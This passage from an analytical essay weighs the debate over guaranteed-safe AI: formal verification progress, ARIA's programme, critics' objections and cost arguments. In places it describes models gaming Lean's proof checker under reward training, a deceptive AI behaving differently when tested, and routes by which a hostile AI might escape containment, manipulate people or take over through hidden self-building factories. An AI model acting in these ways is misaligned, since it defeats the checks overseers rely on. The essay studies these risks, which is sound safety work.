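Hatfield-Dodds can also win the bet if no one builds a lock. That would be evidence about how soon people will do such work, but not about whether a proof can ensure that a lock resists picking. He had offered to discuss making his bets conditional on a registered attempt, which would have tested feasibility more directly, but the final terms don't include that condition.

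In a later comment, the co-author wrote that their estimate had fallen below 10%. They had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and computer security to start within six months, and none had. They did not concede, because they were unsure how far AI assistance alone might get. Nobody in the thread has announced a verified design. The first deadline is the end of December 2026. If three matching locks don't exist by then, Hatfield-Dodds wins the $1,000 and the picking test planned for 2027 won't take place.

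## Whether AI can do the formal work in time

Proving the small seL4 kernel correct took about 20 person-years. At that rate people could verify only a small fraction of the world's software, and guaranteed-safe AI (GSAI) also needs world models and specifications. Both founding papers therefore expect AI to do much of the work. Critics doubt that AI will help early enough or with the hardest parts.

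### What each side predicted

Dickson's fourth limitation is that major AI help with verification against serious AI threats will come with artificial superintelligence, "if it comes at all". He accepts that AI is getting better at finding proofs, but he thinks the greatest difficulties arise earlier, when people build the model and write the specification. He saw little evidence that AI would soon transform that work.

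Dickson also argued that artificial general intelligence would at first be only about as capable as a human expert. Human experts have spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without producing the models that GSAI needs. He saw no reason to expect that several orders of magnitude more expert-level effort would produce them soon. He concluded that the method will come too late if it has to wait for superintelligence.

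Omohundro agreed that timing was the biggest challenge but expected AI to help much sooner. In August 2024 he relayed a forecast from several experts that AI systems would prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026. He believed this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. He expected society to replace its insecure infrastructure only after large AI-powered attacks, so he wanted researchers to have detailed plans ready by then.

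Ammann made predictions about both proofs and world models in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. For proofs, she cited miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems written as formal statements, where success rates had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. For world models, she expected AI assistants like the ones programmers already use, which would suggest parts of a model, edit existing ones and generate surprising consequences for a person to consider. Human experts would stay in charge, because an AI that wrote the whole model could introduce errors by mistake or on purpose.

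She also denied that AI able to do formal work must already be close to explosive self-improvement. Programming assistants and mathematical AI were improving steadily in early 2025, but no explosive self-improvement had followed.

Dickson could be right about models even if Omohundro and Ammann were right about proofs, so the later evidence on each needs separate treatment.

### AI-written proofs in 2025 and 2026

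The optimists were right about proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best result on the miniF2F benchmark was 50% in mid-2024. In August 2025, the Seed-Prover system reached 99.6%. It also solved more than half of PutnamBench, a set of harder problems from a university competition. With a separate geometry program, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

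Those problems all had known answers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on research questions. An unreleased model had written them after the company gave it about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. A proof assistant catches this kind of mistake. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

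News reports disagree about how far others have checked the work. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them and that many still lack independent verification.

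Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat claims that a single agent solved problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model. His warning concerns how OpenAI got the results. Readers can check the Lean proofs without trusting OpenAI or knowing how it produced them, and GSAI relies on this property. They still have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the problem mathematicians care about.

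Lean versions also seem to have become much faster to produce. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. If those figures are right, the formal version added about a fifth to the time. Formal proofs are longer than informal ones, but an AI can write the extra text quickly.

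The forecast of PhD-level theorem proving by 2026 therefore looks correct, and may have been too cautious. Whether theorem proving then led to rapid progress in safety is a separate question.

### Where Tegmark's 82% comes from

Tegmark promotes what he calls vericoding, in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. In a November 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI* (also the title of his 2023 talk), he reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, and said they would obviously soon get much better.

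The figures come from the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, which Tegmark co-wrote. It contains 12,504 specifications, and the main experiments used more than 2,000 in each language. One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers, each a list of digits. The specification requires that the result contain only 0s and 1s and that its value equal the sum of the inputs' values.

The researchers gave each task to nine language models. Each model filled in the missing program and proof. Software checked the answer for known tricks, such as a command that makes the verifier skip a step, and then the programming language's own verifier checked the proof. If either check failed, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

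Tegmark's percentages count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. No single model did as well.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The same caution applies to his claim that success at proving existing programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 68% was the score of one model, Claude 3 Opus, while the 96% combined the results of several models. The best single model in 2025 scored 89%, which is still a large improvement.

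Bursuc and colleagues give several possible reasons for the gap between Dafny and Rust. Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit, while a Rust program uses numbers of fixed size, and its proof must show that they never overflow. The proof of the 32-bit absolute-value program failed for this reason. The models had probably also seen less code written for Verus, a newer tool. For Lean, the researchers suspect that the models had learned mostly from mathematical proofs and had seen few proofs about programs.

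The tasks are also small. Most require one function, and a solution typically takes fewer than 100 lines. Longer solutions failed more often. The addition task is one of 62 on arithmetic with very large numbers. The nine models together solved 48% of those in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Rust, even with ten attempts each.

Later work has gone well beyond 100 lines. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts how ten AI agents in 2026 wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. Tegmark said in his talk that his collaborators were verifying the messaging app Signal. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, also from 2026, tests models on completing and repairing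 proofs inside an existing codebase, which is closer to what a working programmer does.

Interest has also spread beyond AI safety. Willison (2025), in *Prediction*, relayed a forecast by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann that AI will bring formal verification into ordinary programming. By 2026 companies in the field were raising tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in venture capital. Omohundro's forecast was therefore broadly right for software, though the help came without superintelligence.

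### Flaws underneath verified code

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of how far the proofs about lean-zip could be relied on. An AI agent was told to attack the code, which it received without the theorems and documentation so that nothing would reveal that the code had been verified. The agent used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of deliberately strange inputs to make it fail.

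The agent found no memory errors in the verified code in more than 105 million runs. This is impressive, because memory errors have affected ordinary compression libraries for decades. The agent did find a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs.

The proofs were correct, but they assumed that the runtime worked. The overflow affected every version of Lean released by then, so a program with a correct proof could still have been open to attack. Researchers have removed a similar assumption about the compiler from the seL4 proof for some processors. Developers could do the same for Lean's runtime, but somebody has to notice each assumption and remove it.

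A flaw in the proof checker itself would be worse, because a gatekeeper could accept a false proof. The 300-line program that Tegmark mentions checks proofs in MetaMath, which has very simple rules, but many AI provers write in Lean, whose rules are much more complicated. Lean has had flaws that let false proofs through, and someone used one to build a fake disproof of a famous conjecture. Reviewers who read that proof could see that it exploited the flaw.

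In 2026 one specialist in formal methods bet another $256 that within a year someone would publish a flawed AI-written Lean proof of an apparently important result. The proof must pass the standard checks, and experts must take at least 48 hours to expose the flaw, which could be in Lean or in the way the proof states the problem.

The bettor who expects this points out that AI companies now train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts. This training rewards a false proof that Lean accepts as much as a real one, and models trained by reward have often learned to cheat. OpenAI has reported several flaws in Lean to its developers, but the bettor does not know whether people found all of them by searching or whether some turned up when a model cheated in training.

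The other also expects more flaws but thinks the experts will find any cheating quickly. Software can export a finished proof as a plain list of definitions and steps, with no code that could interfere with a reader's computer. Several independently written checkers can then examine the proof, and a trick that gets past one will probably fail in another. Researchers are also building a verified checker for Lean.

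A gatekeeper could use the same defences. They are much more practical than trying to understand the AI that wrote the proof, but they make the trusted component larger than 300 lines of Python.

### Specifications and world models

Most tests of AI provers start from a prewritten formal statement, so they cannot settle Dickson's main doubt. Bursuc and colleagues call writing specifications an important problem but leave it out of their tests. Two other benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER, test whether a model can turn a description into a specification, and *VerifyThisBench* (2025) requires a model to produce the specification, program and proof together.

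Bursuc and colleagues measured the problem indirectly, because they used language models to produce many of their specifications. The models wrote some from ordinary documentation, which is autoformalization, and translated others from specifications in another programming language. A language model also checked the translations for requirements lost from the source. When the researchers inspected a random sample of the tasks that models had solved, they found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations.

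The addition task shows how a weak specification can hide a failure. If a translated specification kept the rule that the result contain only 0s and 1s but omitted the rule about the sum, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The verifier would accept the proof, and the benchmark would count the program as a success.

A flaw rate of about a quarter is high for short programs with clear purposes. People, not AI, wrote some of the weak specifications. But the flaws remained after an automatic review, which is a reason for caution about Ammann's plan to have AI systems look for gaps in specifications. Newer models may well do better.

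There is less measurable evidence on whether AI can build world models. Ammann cited WorldCoder, a research system in which a language model writes a program describing how its environment behaves, as evidence that AI could help. Such a program can predict what the system has seen so far without being a sound overapproximation, which would have to include every behavior the environment could produce.

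Suppose an AI assistant drafts the model of the water tank. It could read the pump's manual, fill in the pumping rate and ask whether more than 5 cubic metres an hour could ever flow in. This would help, because the engineers might not have thought to ask. But the answer depends on the rainfall and the drains, and proving theorems faster won't reveal it.

Dickson's argument about expert labour is strongest for systems that nobody understands yet. Thousands of AI assistants could make a great difference where engineers already understand a system but have never had time to describe it formally. Ammann believes there are more such systems than people expect. Her examples are electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, while Dickson was thinking of viruses and human minds.

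Ammann comes close to Dickson's diagnosis in *Safeguarded AI*, her 2026 plan for the programme of the same name. She writes that as proving gets easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must understand and audit carefully. Her reading list includes a March 2026 paper that calls the formalisation of intent a "grand challenge". She proposes tools that help people say what they want and show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. These tools are goals of the programme, so they aren't yet evidence that the problem is getting easier.

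### ARIA's change of plan

The British funding agency ARIA has put £59 million behind Safeguarded AI, which makes the programme the best place to look for a demonstration of the whole approach. It began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original case, and ARIA divided the work into three parts:

1. a common language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proof certificates;
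2. machine learning to help experts build models and to train AI systems that a verifier can check;
3. applications in the real world, such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit for the second part. ARIA wrote that the programme could succeed only if it demonstrated a working gatekeeper in a safety-critical field. It hoped this demonstration would build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

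In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million to the first part, because general-purpose AI had improved so quickly that ARIA no longer saw a need to train specialised systems. It later dropped the planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

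ARIA gave another reason on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. The original plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper would have offered a safer way to use it than an ordinary chat service. ARIA now considers that assumption false. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead.

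The change supports both sides on timing. AI became useful for formal work earlier than the programme's founders had planned, as Omohundro and Ammann had predicted. But by ARIA's own account, risky AI also became available before a gatekeeper was ready to contain it, which is close to what Dickson meant by "too late". Ammann may still be right that AI could do formal work without an intelligence explosion, but AI could also become dangerous well before one. AI agents that can verify a compression library are also getting very good at finding security holes in unverified software.

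The new focus on cybersecurity also fits the evidence. Programs already have exact rules, so there is less to model. Dickson accepted from the start that formal verification works for code.

Ammann still hopes that ARIA's work will later reach physical systems such as power grids, transport and medical devices, with the help of neural certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object that guarantees a property and is much easier to check than to find. For the chemical vessel that loses a tenth of its deviation each hour, the range from −10 to 10 degrees is a simple certificate. If the deviation is within that range now, an hour later it is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 degrees in either direction. The same calculation applies to every later hour, so the deviation stays within the range.

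A power grid controlled by a neural network is too complicated for anyone to find its safe region by hand. An AI could train a second network to describe that region, and a checker would then confirm that the grid can't leave it in one step. This is a good use of AI because a bad guess would fail the check. But the checker needs equations for the grid, so the certificate is only as reliable as those equations.

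By June 2026 ARIA had reported work in progress on its tools and some early results from the applications. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and chosen promising uses for AI. The team was still working with industrial partners to build and test products. The interviews suggest that much of the modelling depends on knowledge that people have to supply. ARIA was also inviting teams to verify security-critical components or to attack verified ones, and it said its larger demonstrations were still to come.

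### Was it vaporware?

Hatfield-Dodds complained in early 2025 that GSAI was "vaporware", a product announced but not delivered. He wrote that he would love to see a demonstration, even if it meant losing his bet, but that detailed papers and posts did not persuade him.

A commenter called this unfair. The framework paper was less than a year old and the 2023 paper about a year and a half old, and ARIA and others were funding projects that would serve as tests. The commenter knew of no GSAI researcher who had promised a significant project for 2024. Several had chosen to clarify the concepts first and wait for AI to get better at formalisation and programming. The commenter agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but thought this hardly compared with *Duke Nukem Forever*, a video game notorious for years of delays.

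Another commenter, whose view was closer to Hatfield-Dodds's, thought most of the proposals were in their infancy or needed AI so capable that the plan would no longer matter. The commenter still thought enough could be saved to be useful, above all in software security.

The reply was fair when the commenter wrote it. Waiting for better AI was also a sensible strategy, as later progress has shown. A researcher who spent 2024 writing proofs by hand would have done work that AI agents could do much faster two years later.

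The defence is weaker in October 2026, when the framework is almost two and a half years old. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint no longer holds for verified software, because AI agents have written and verified a useful library, lean-zip, that withstood a serious attack. But lean-zip has no world model and no gatekeeper between an untrusted AI and a physical system. ARIA promised to demonstrate a gatekeeper in a safety-critical domain, though not for 2024. It has since cancelled the funding round meant to take its physical applications further, but it could still produce a demonstration before the programme ends in 2027. Until someone demonstrates such a gatekeeper, the complaint applies to the part of GSAI that goes beyond ordinary formal verification.

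Omohundro wanted to prepare comprehensive design principles for when society demanded safe infrastructure. A commenter on Dickson's essay suggested to him that working examples and tutorials would be more useful, because most engineers don't know how to build a provably safe system, and even one example would show them that it is possible and affordable.

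## Which risks the approach would reduce, and at what cost

A gatekeeper could stop the AI that plans a power grid's output from causing a blackout, but it would not stop an AI that somebody else runs without a gatekeeper from attacking the grid over the internet. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI (GSAI) have aimed to prevent both, and whether the approach is worth the resources it requires depends partly on which aim they are defending.

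### From controlling AGI to running a power grid

Tegmark and Omohundro have the widest aim. They cite the Center for AI Safety's survey of catastrophic risks, which covers bioterrorism, automated warfare and AI that seeks power, and write that provably safe systems "could counteract each of the risks". They want to control AGI itself. They also suggest limiting how fast the most advanced AI develops by controlling AI chips and their supply chains.

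*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is almost as ambitious. Dalrymple and colleagues propose engineering strategies for making AI systems reliably avoid harm, including those more intelligent than humans, and they write of "solving this problem in general". They add that a technical solution is not enough unless people adopt it worldwide.

In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro described the narrower goal of infrastructure that AI cannot attack, which would still give people some control over AI. He wrote that once the hardware that runs AI has provable protections, people can put hard limits on an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself.

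Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* focuses on AI systems more capable than those that can significantly help malicious people cause large-scale harm, but not capable enough to discover new physical principles by computation alone and exploit them. The upper limit makes sense for a method that relies on world models, because an AI that knew more physics than its overseers could use effects that their model leaves out.

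AI systems in this band might manipulate the people who talk to them, spread to other computers like malware, or do research that improves their own abilities. Ammann expects today's tests and training methods to be inadequate for these systems. She proposes containing such an AI while still getting useful answers from it, rather than changing its goals. She compares this with AI control, a field of research on using powerful AI safely even if it is hostile.

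Ammann's strongest examples, such as power grids and supply chains, are narrow applications, but she thinks developers could cover many applications by repeating the modelling, specification and proof for each one.

Containment protects people from the AI behind the gatekeeper, while secure infrastructure should also protect them from AI that other people run. Suppose 100 developers each run an AI system that has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 63%. If 90 of the developers install perfect gatekeepers, it falls to about 10%. Reducing the remaining risk would require defences that work against the other ten systems.

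### What an AI could do outside protected infrastructure

Ammann expects GSAI to become strategically important by helping to secure critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport. This would make it harder for malicious people or AI systems to cause widespread damage while society adapts to more capable AI. Present security could be much better. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years.

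One commenter argued that protecting existing infrastructure is "a partial solution at best" because an AI could build its own. Some reasonably capable robots in a hidden place could build machines that build more machines, until the AI had whatever it needed to take over without breaking into a protected system.

Omohundro had no complete answer and said he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well. He suggested networks of sensors, with proofs that each sensor transmits nothing unless it detects a specified situation. Countries might then agree by treaty to allow sensors that detect hidden AI, knowing that they couldn't be used to spy on anything else. The proofs would address privacy, but they wouldn't show that a sensor can detect a factory under a mountain.

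Limits on computing power have a similar gap, because new chips that refuse to run unproven code do not restrict the chips people already own. Omohundro noted in 2024 that Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, could run on a $90 Raspberry Pi computer. In early 2025 he wrote that the problem would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments can regulate, but that recent results suggested even models small enough to run on a phone might be capable of harm.

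Secure machines also don't protect people from persuasion. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's project list, a commenter imagined an AI using a convincing but wrong argument to talk someone in an impregnable fortress into giving up their goals. The commenter asked whether that person still had secure property.

Omohundro expects the transition to proven infrastructure to be the most dangerous period. He wrote that it "may involve great hardship and loss of life", partly because older systems not designed for verification will be open to attack. This seriously limits infrastructure as an answer to hostile AI, but it is also a reason to start early, since every system engineers secure beforehand gives attackers one fewer target.

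### The price of rebuilding

Tegmark and Omohundro think provable safety is worth a fair amount of inconvenience and possibly a great deal of money. They put the world's economic output in 2023 at $105 trillion and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. They are arguing about how much people should be willing to pay and do not estimate the actual cost. Their argument also assumes that the spending would ensure survival. If the new infrastructure removed only a tenth of the risk, it would justify much less spending.

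*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that developers could reuse a good specification and verification method, whereas thorough testing has to start again with each new AI system. That gives a reason to expect the cost per system to fall. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to skip safety measures when the added cost, often called a safety tax, is high.

Suppose testing costs £10 million per system, while GSAI costs £150 million to set up and £1 million per system. Testing is cheaper in total for up to 16 systems. GSAI is cheaper for 17 or more, and at 17 it costs £167 million compared with £170 million for testing.

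These savings apply when new AI systems do the same job. A company that moves from power grids to supply chains needs a new world model and a new specification, so it may have to repeat much of the set-up work. Ammann's plan to achieve generality through many narrow uses therefore depends on how much of this work developers can share between domains and how much AI can do.

A commenter on the project list thought that securing society's software, hardware and institutions would take at least a five- to ten-year Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI assistance. They accepted that AI could automate much of the work, but worried about persuading programmers to change their habits and about upgrading physical equipment. Omohundro replied that programmers wouldn't have to learn formal verification, only to realise that it matters and have AI do it, though he called the human response "the great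 unknown".

### Competing with AI that needs no proof

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but considers it "uncompetitive" as a replacement for generally capable AI. If explicit software cannot match machine learning, as he suspects, relying on it would mean giving up some capabilities.

Omohundro answered that there is "no need to eliminate machine learning", because a learned system can search for the solution as long as it also supplies a proof. This is a good reply if the 2023 plan to deploy ordinary code instead of neural networks is no longer essential. Companies would then choose between a learned system that must prove its answers and one that doesn't have to.

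A system that needs no proof has an advantage. Suppose an AI can find a plan that cuts a grid's fuel costs by 10%, but the best plan it can prove safe cuts them by only 7%. The grid's owner might gladly accept the smaller saving to avoid blackouts. A software company whose rivals release new products every day might not wait a week for a proof, especially if other people would bear most of the harm from a failure.

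Omohundro argued on the project list that an AI unable to prove its plan safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". A commenter replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use seemed almost certain to be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even with a massive effort to improve verification. Both could be right, since Omohundro was arguing about what people should allow and the commenter was predicting what would happen to those who followed the rule. In that case, the rule would work only if governments made everyone follow it.

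*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* claims that GSAI could plausibly remain competitive with AI that has no safety guarantees. This is easiest to believe for aircraft and medical devices, where regulators already require extensive safety evidence from every competitor. General-purpose assistants compete on the range of things they can do, so the claim is harder to believe for them.

### Putting a loop around a tool

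Hatfield-Dodds also argues that "tool AI", which answers questions but doesn't act on its own, is unstable. As soon as a company releases such a tool, someone will ask it for the best action, written as commands for a robot. A program can send the robot's situation to the tool, carry out the reply, and repeat. He says this "trivial for-loop" is the only general difference between a tool and an agent.

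Omohundro replied that people don't need AI systems that have their own goals and can take any action to achieve them. He wrote that an AI that accepts only formally specified problems and returns only solutions with proofs could do "just as well" at solving any problem humans want solved.

If an AI directs a robot in a loop, requiring a proof before each command is carried out still works, provided the gatekeeper controls the robot. The thousandth command gets the same check as the first. The combined system is an agent, but it can act only within its specification. The specification has to require that the robot can always return to safety, because a series of individually safe commands could otherwise leave it with no safe way out.

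The reply fails if someone can run the AI without the gatekeeper. A thief who copies the model's parameters can put the loop around it on any computer that doesn't require proofs. Omohundro's tool is stable only if developers can keep the model from being stolen, or if all sufficiently powerful hardware blocks unproven code. Hatfield-Dodds's argument is strong when a company merely hopes its customers will use a tool as intended, but the hardware controls in the 2023 paper would weaken it.

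Even a system that returns only proven answers could help an attacker, who might submit a program and ask for an input that makes the program reveal a password. This is a precise formal problem, and anyone can check the answer by running the program, so the AI would be answering exactly as Omohundro proposes. To prevent this, the AI's owners would have to restrict who may submit problems, or write a specification that excludes such attacks but still lets people test their own software.

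"Just as well" is also too strong for problems that nobody can state formally, which is why Ammann excludes chatbots. Many people want help with a letter or a decision, and if a tool accepts only formal specifications, they would have to get that help from AI that gives no guarantee.

### Narrow examples and general AI

In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates use narrow domains to argue that GSAI is feasible, but near-future AI in general to argue that it is important. He made a similar complaint about how advocates discuss other methods. Sometimes they present GSAI as an extension or complement of current practice, he wrote, and sometimes they call current practice irresponsible and inadequate. He said that the conflicting claims often come from different advocates.

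In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the approach is both important and feasible. They argue for its importance by discussing human extinction, but then set aside the problem of formally specifying a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and turn to "easier and very well-specified challenges" in cybersecurity, blockchains, privacy and critical infrastructure. They openly describe these as steps towards the larger goal, and solving them would be valuable anyway. But writing a rule against logging in without a valid password gives little evidence that anyone can write a rule against human extinction.

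*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also combines the two kinds of argument, with more hedging. One of its examples is an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate, with a proof that its plan won't damage ecosystems. Later, Dalrymple and colleagues write that verified sensors, remote off switches and limits on where a device can operate may be feasible even if the most ambitious proposals are not. But evidence that verified sensors are feasible doesn't make the climate example more likely to work.

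The comparison with other methods also varies within the framework paper. The abstract says the paper will argue for "the necessity of this approach" and for the inadequacy of the main alternatives. The conclusion says that the approach "may be necessary" and that different methods should form a complementary portfolio. Testing can be insufficient alone and still useful in combination, but "may be necessary" is a weaker claim than "necessary", and the paper elsewhere allows that GSAI might not be the only way to get quantitative guarantees.

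Ammann says GSAI is not a general solution to AI risk, and she bases her case for its importance on the same domains where she considers it feasible. She argues that securing a power grid matters because it limits the damage that a hostile AI elsewhere could do. Her argument could still fail if hostile AI found other ways to gain power, but it doesn't require anyone to specify safety for a chatbot.

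Hatfield-Dodds's complaint therefore applies more to both founding papers than to Ammann's reply, and he was generous to attribute so much of the inconsistency to differences between advocates.

### Software security as AI safety work

Verified software is the part of the programme with the best evidence behind it, so its relevance to AI safety matters. Under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter wrote that improving "the sorry state of software security" would be great, and that AI might make it affordable, "but it's not really an AI safety agenda". The commenter later clarified that it can be part of one.

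Others defended a closer connection between secure software and AI safety. One said secure software would help with AI control, since a system meant to contain an AI shouldn't have holes the AI can use. Another worried about theft. A developer might plan to use a powerful AI that reliably follows good intentions to slow the race towards superintelligence. If a hostile government steals a copy and uses it for the opposite purpose, the plan may fail even though the AI was safe. The commenter thought the leading AI companies were nowhere near secure enough to stop a determined state.

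Ammann argues that verification is better suited to defence than AI tools that find and fix bugs, because attackers can use the same tools. If a program has 100 security flaws and a defender's tool finds 90% of them, ten remain. An attacker with an equally good tool, searching independently, would find about nine of those and might need only one. A proof that rules out a whole class of flaws leaves none of that class to find. Attackers can still look for flaws in whatever the proof assumes, as the test of the compression library lean-zip showed, so Ammann goes too far in suggesting that verification could let defenders "exit the cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely".

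Security work reduces AI risks that involve breaking into computers, including model theft, escape from a controlled environment and attacks on infrastructure. It does little about an AI that already has permission to act. For example, an AI system that has the password to a company's bank account doesn't need a security hole to misuse the money. Calling security work AI safety is reasonable as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for work on how AI systems use the access people give them.

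One GSAI researcher came close to endorsing the view that the approach is about systems written by extremely powerful developers who happen to be AIs, and not about AI itself. This view describes the verified software well, but it leaves out Ammann's goal of containing an AI that might be unsafe even to talk to.

### One layer of defence among several

The GSAI researcher who objected to the word "guaranteed" sees the approach as some of the slices in a "Swiss cheese" defence. In this model from accident research, every layer of protection has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the layers line up. The researcher values GSAI partly because its holes may be in different places from those of other methods.

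Another commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked why the researcher held this view, because it didn't match how they thought of GSAI. The researcher replied that anything short of a cure-all is Swiss cheese. A later comment took Ammann to mean that GSAI is not itself a Swiss cheese approach, and pointed out that the whole collection of safety methods, including GSAI, could still be one.

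The framework paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, supports this distinction. It recommends "defence in depth", with several layers of protection, and says funders should support cheap methods such as testing alongside ambitious ones. It places GSAI at the more expensive end of a range of methods, where the assurances are stronger, rather than treating it as another imperfect layer like the rest. But it also proposes runtime monitors and backup systems in case the world model is wrong, so in practice it allows for failures in GSAI too.

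The 2023 paper is harder to read as proposing one layer of safety among several. Tegmark and Omohundro call other safety work valuable, but they also write that proponents of other approaches "owe a detailed explanation of how they guarantee success". That demand makes little sense for a layer meant to work alongside others. The researcher with the Swiss cheese view agreed that the paper had failed to convey a layered outlook.

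Safety layers help most when they fail for different reasons. A gatekeeper and a runtime monitor that use the same world model may both miss a hazard that the model leaves out. Testers who try the system in the real world might find the hazard, because their results don't depend on that model. This is a practical reason to keep paying for tests even where a proof exists.

### Two grounds for stopping AGI

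In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued that AGI without provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones, should be illegal. He compared this proposal to the American ban on selling a drug without figures on how many people suffer side effects. He offered his verified addition program as evidence that the demand was not impossible to meet.

Asking only for quantitative bounds is weaker than the 2023 paper's demand for proof. An AI developer might offer statistics from tests, as drug companies do from trials. But a deceptive AI system, unlike a drug, might recognise a test and behave differently during it, which is a good reason to want more than test results.

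Tegmark and Omohundro expect a law that bans AGI without a formal safety guarantee to make companies invest heavily in safety, much as drug regulation makes drug companies pay for clinical trials. That works if companies can meet the requirement. Nobody has shown how to write a safety specification for a general-purpose AGI, so the ban could last indefinitely. Its supporters may consider that acceptable, but they would then be relying on the law rather than verification to keep people safe.

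Omohundro signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, and wrote that a pause would be great if it were possible. He thought the safest option was not to build AI at all, and the next safest was a pause long enough to build safe infrastructure, but he believed the opportunity for either had passed. A commenter doubted that proofs about voting systems and markets could be an alternative to pausing, since they don't address dangers such as bioweapons made by AI. Omohundro replied that these modest aims were only for the initial stage, and that a pause would have lasting value only if people used the time to prepare provable safety.

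Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also want developers to stop, but they don't ask for proof of safety. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the real world works. They add that such a proof probably wouldn't be worth the cost even if it were possible, and that they approve of society taking justified risks.

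Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with present knowledge would go wrong by default. They compare it to a car heading for a cliff rather than one with faulty seat belts. Tegmark would require developers to show that the risk is low enough, while Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know already that it is far too high. Both positions rule out building superintelligence now, but refuting the case for formal verification would not refute the case for stopping.

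Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the limits of proof with the Rowhammer attack, which can change a memory cell even if a proof based on the circuit diagram shows that the program cannot. Omohundro uses the same attack to argue for more proof. He wants engineers to model the electrical effect formally and then have AI rewrite programs so that they provably never access memory in patterns that trigger it. That could stop Rowhammer, but only because researchers have already discovered it and know what to add to the model.
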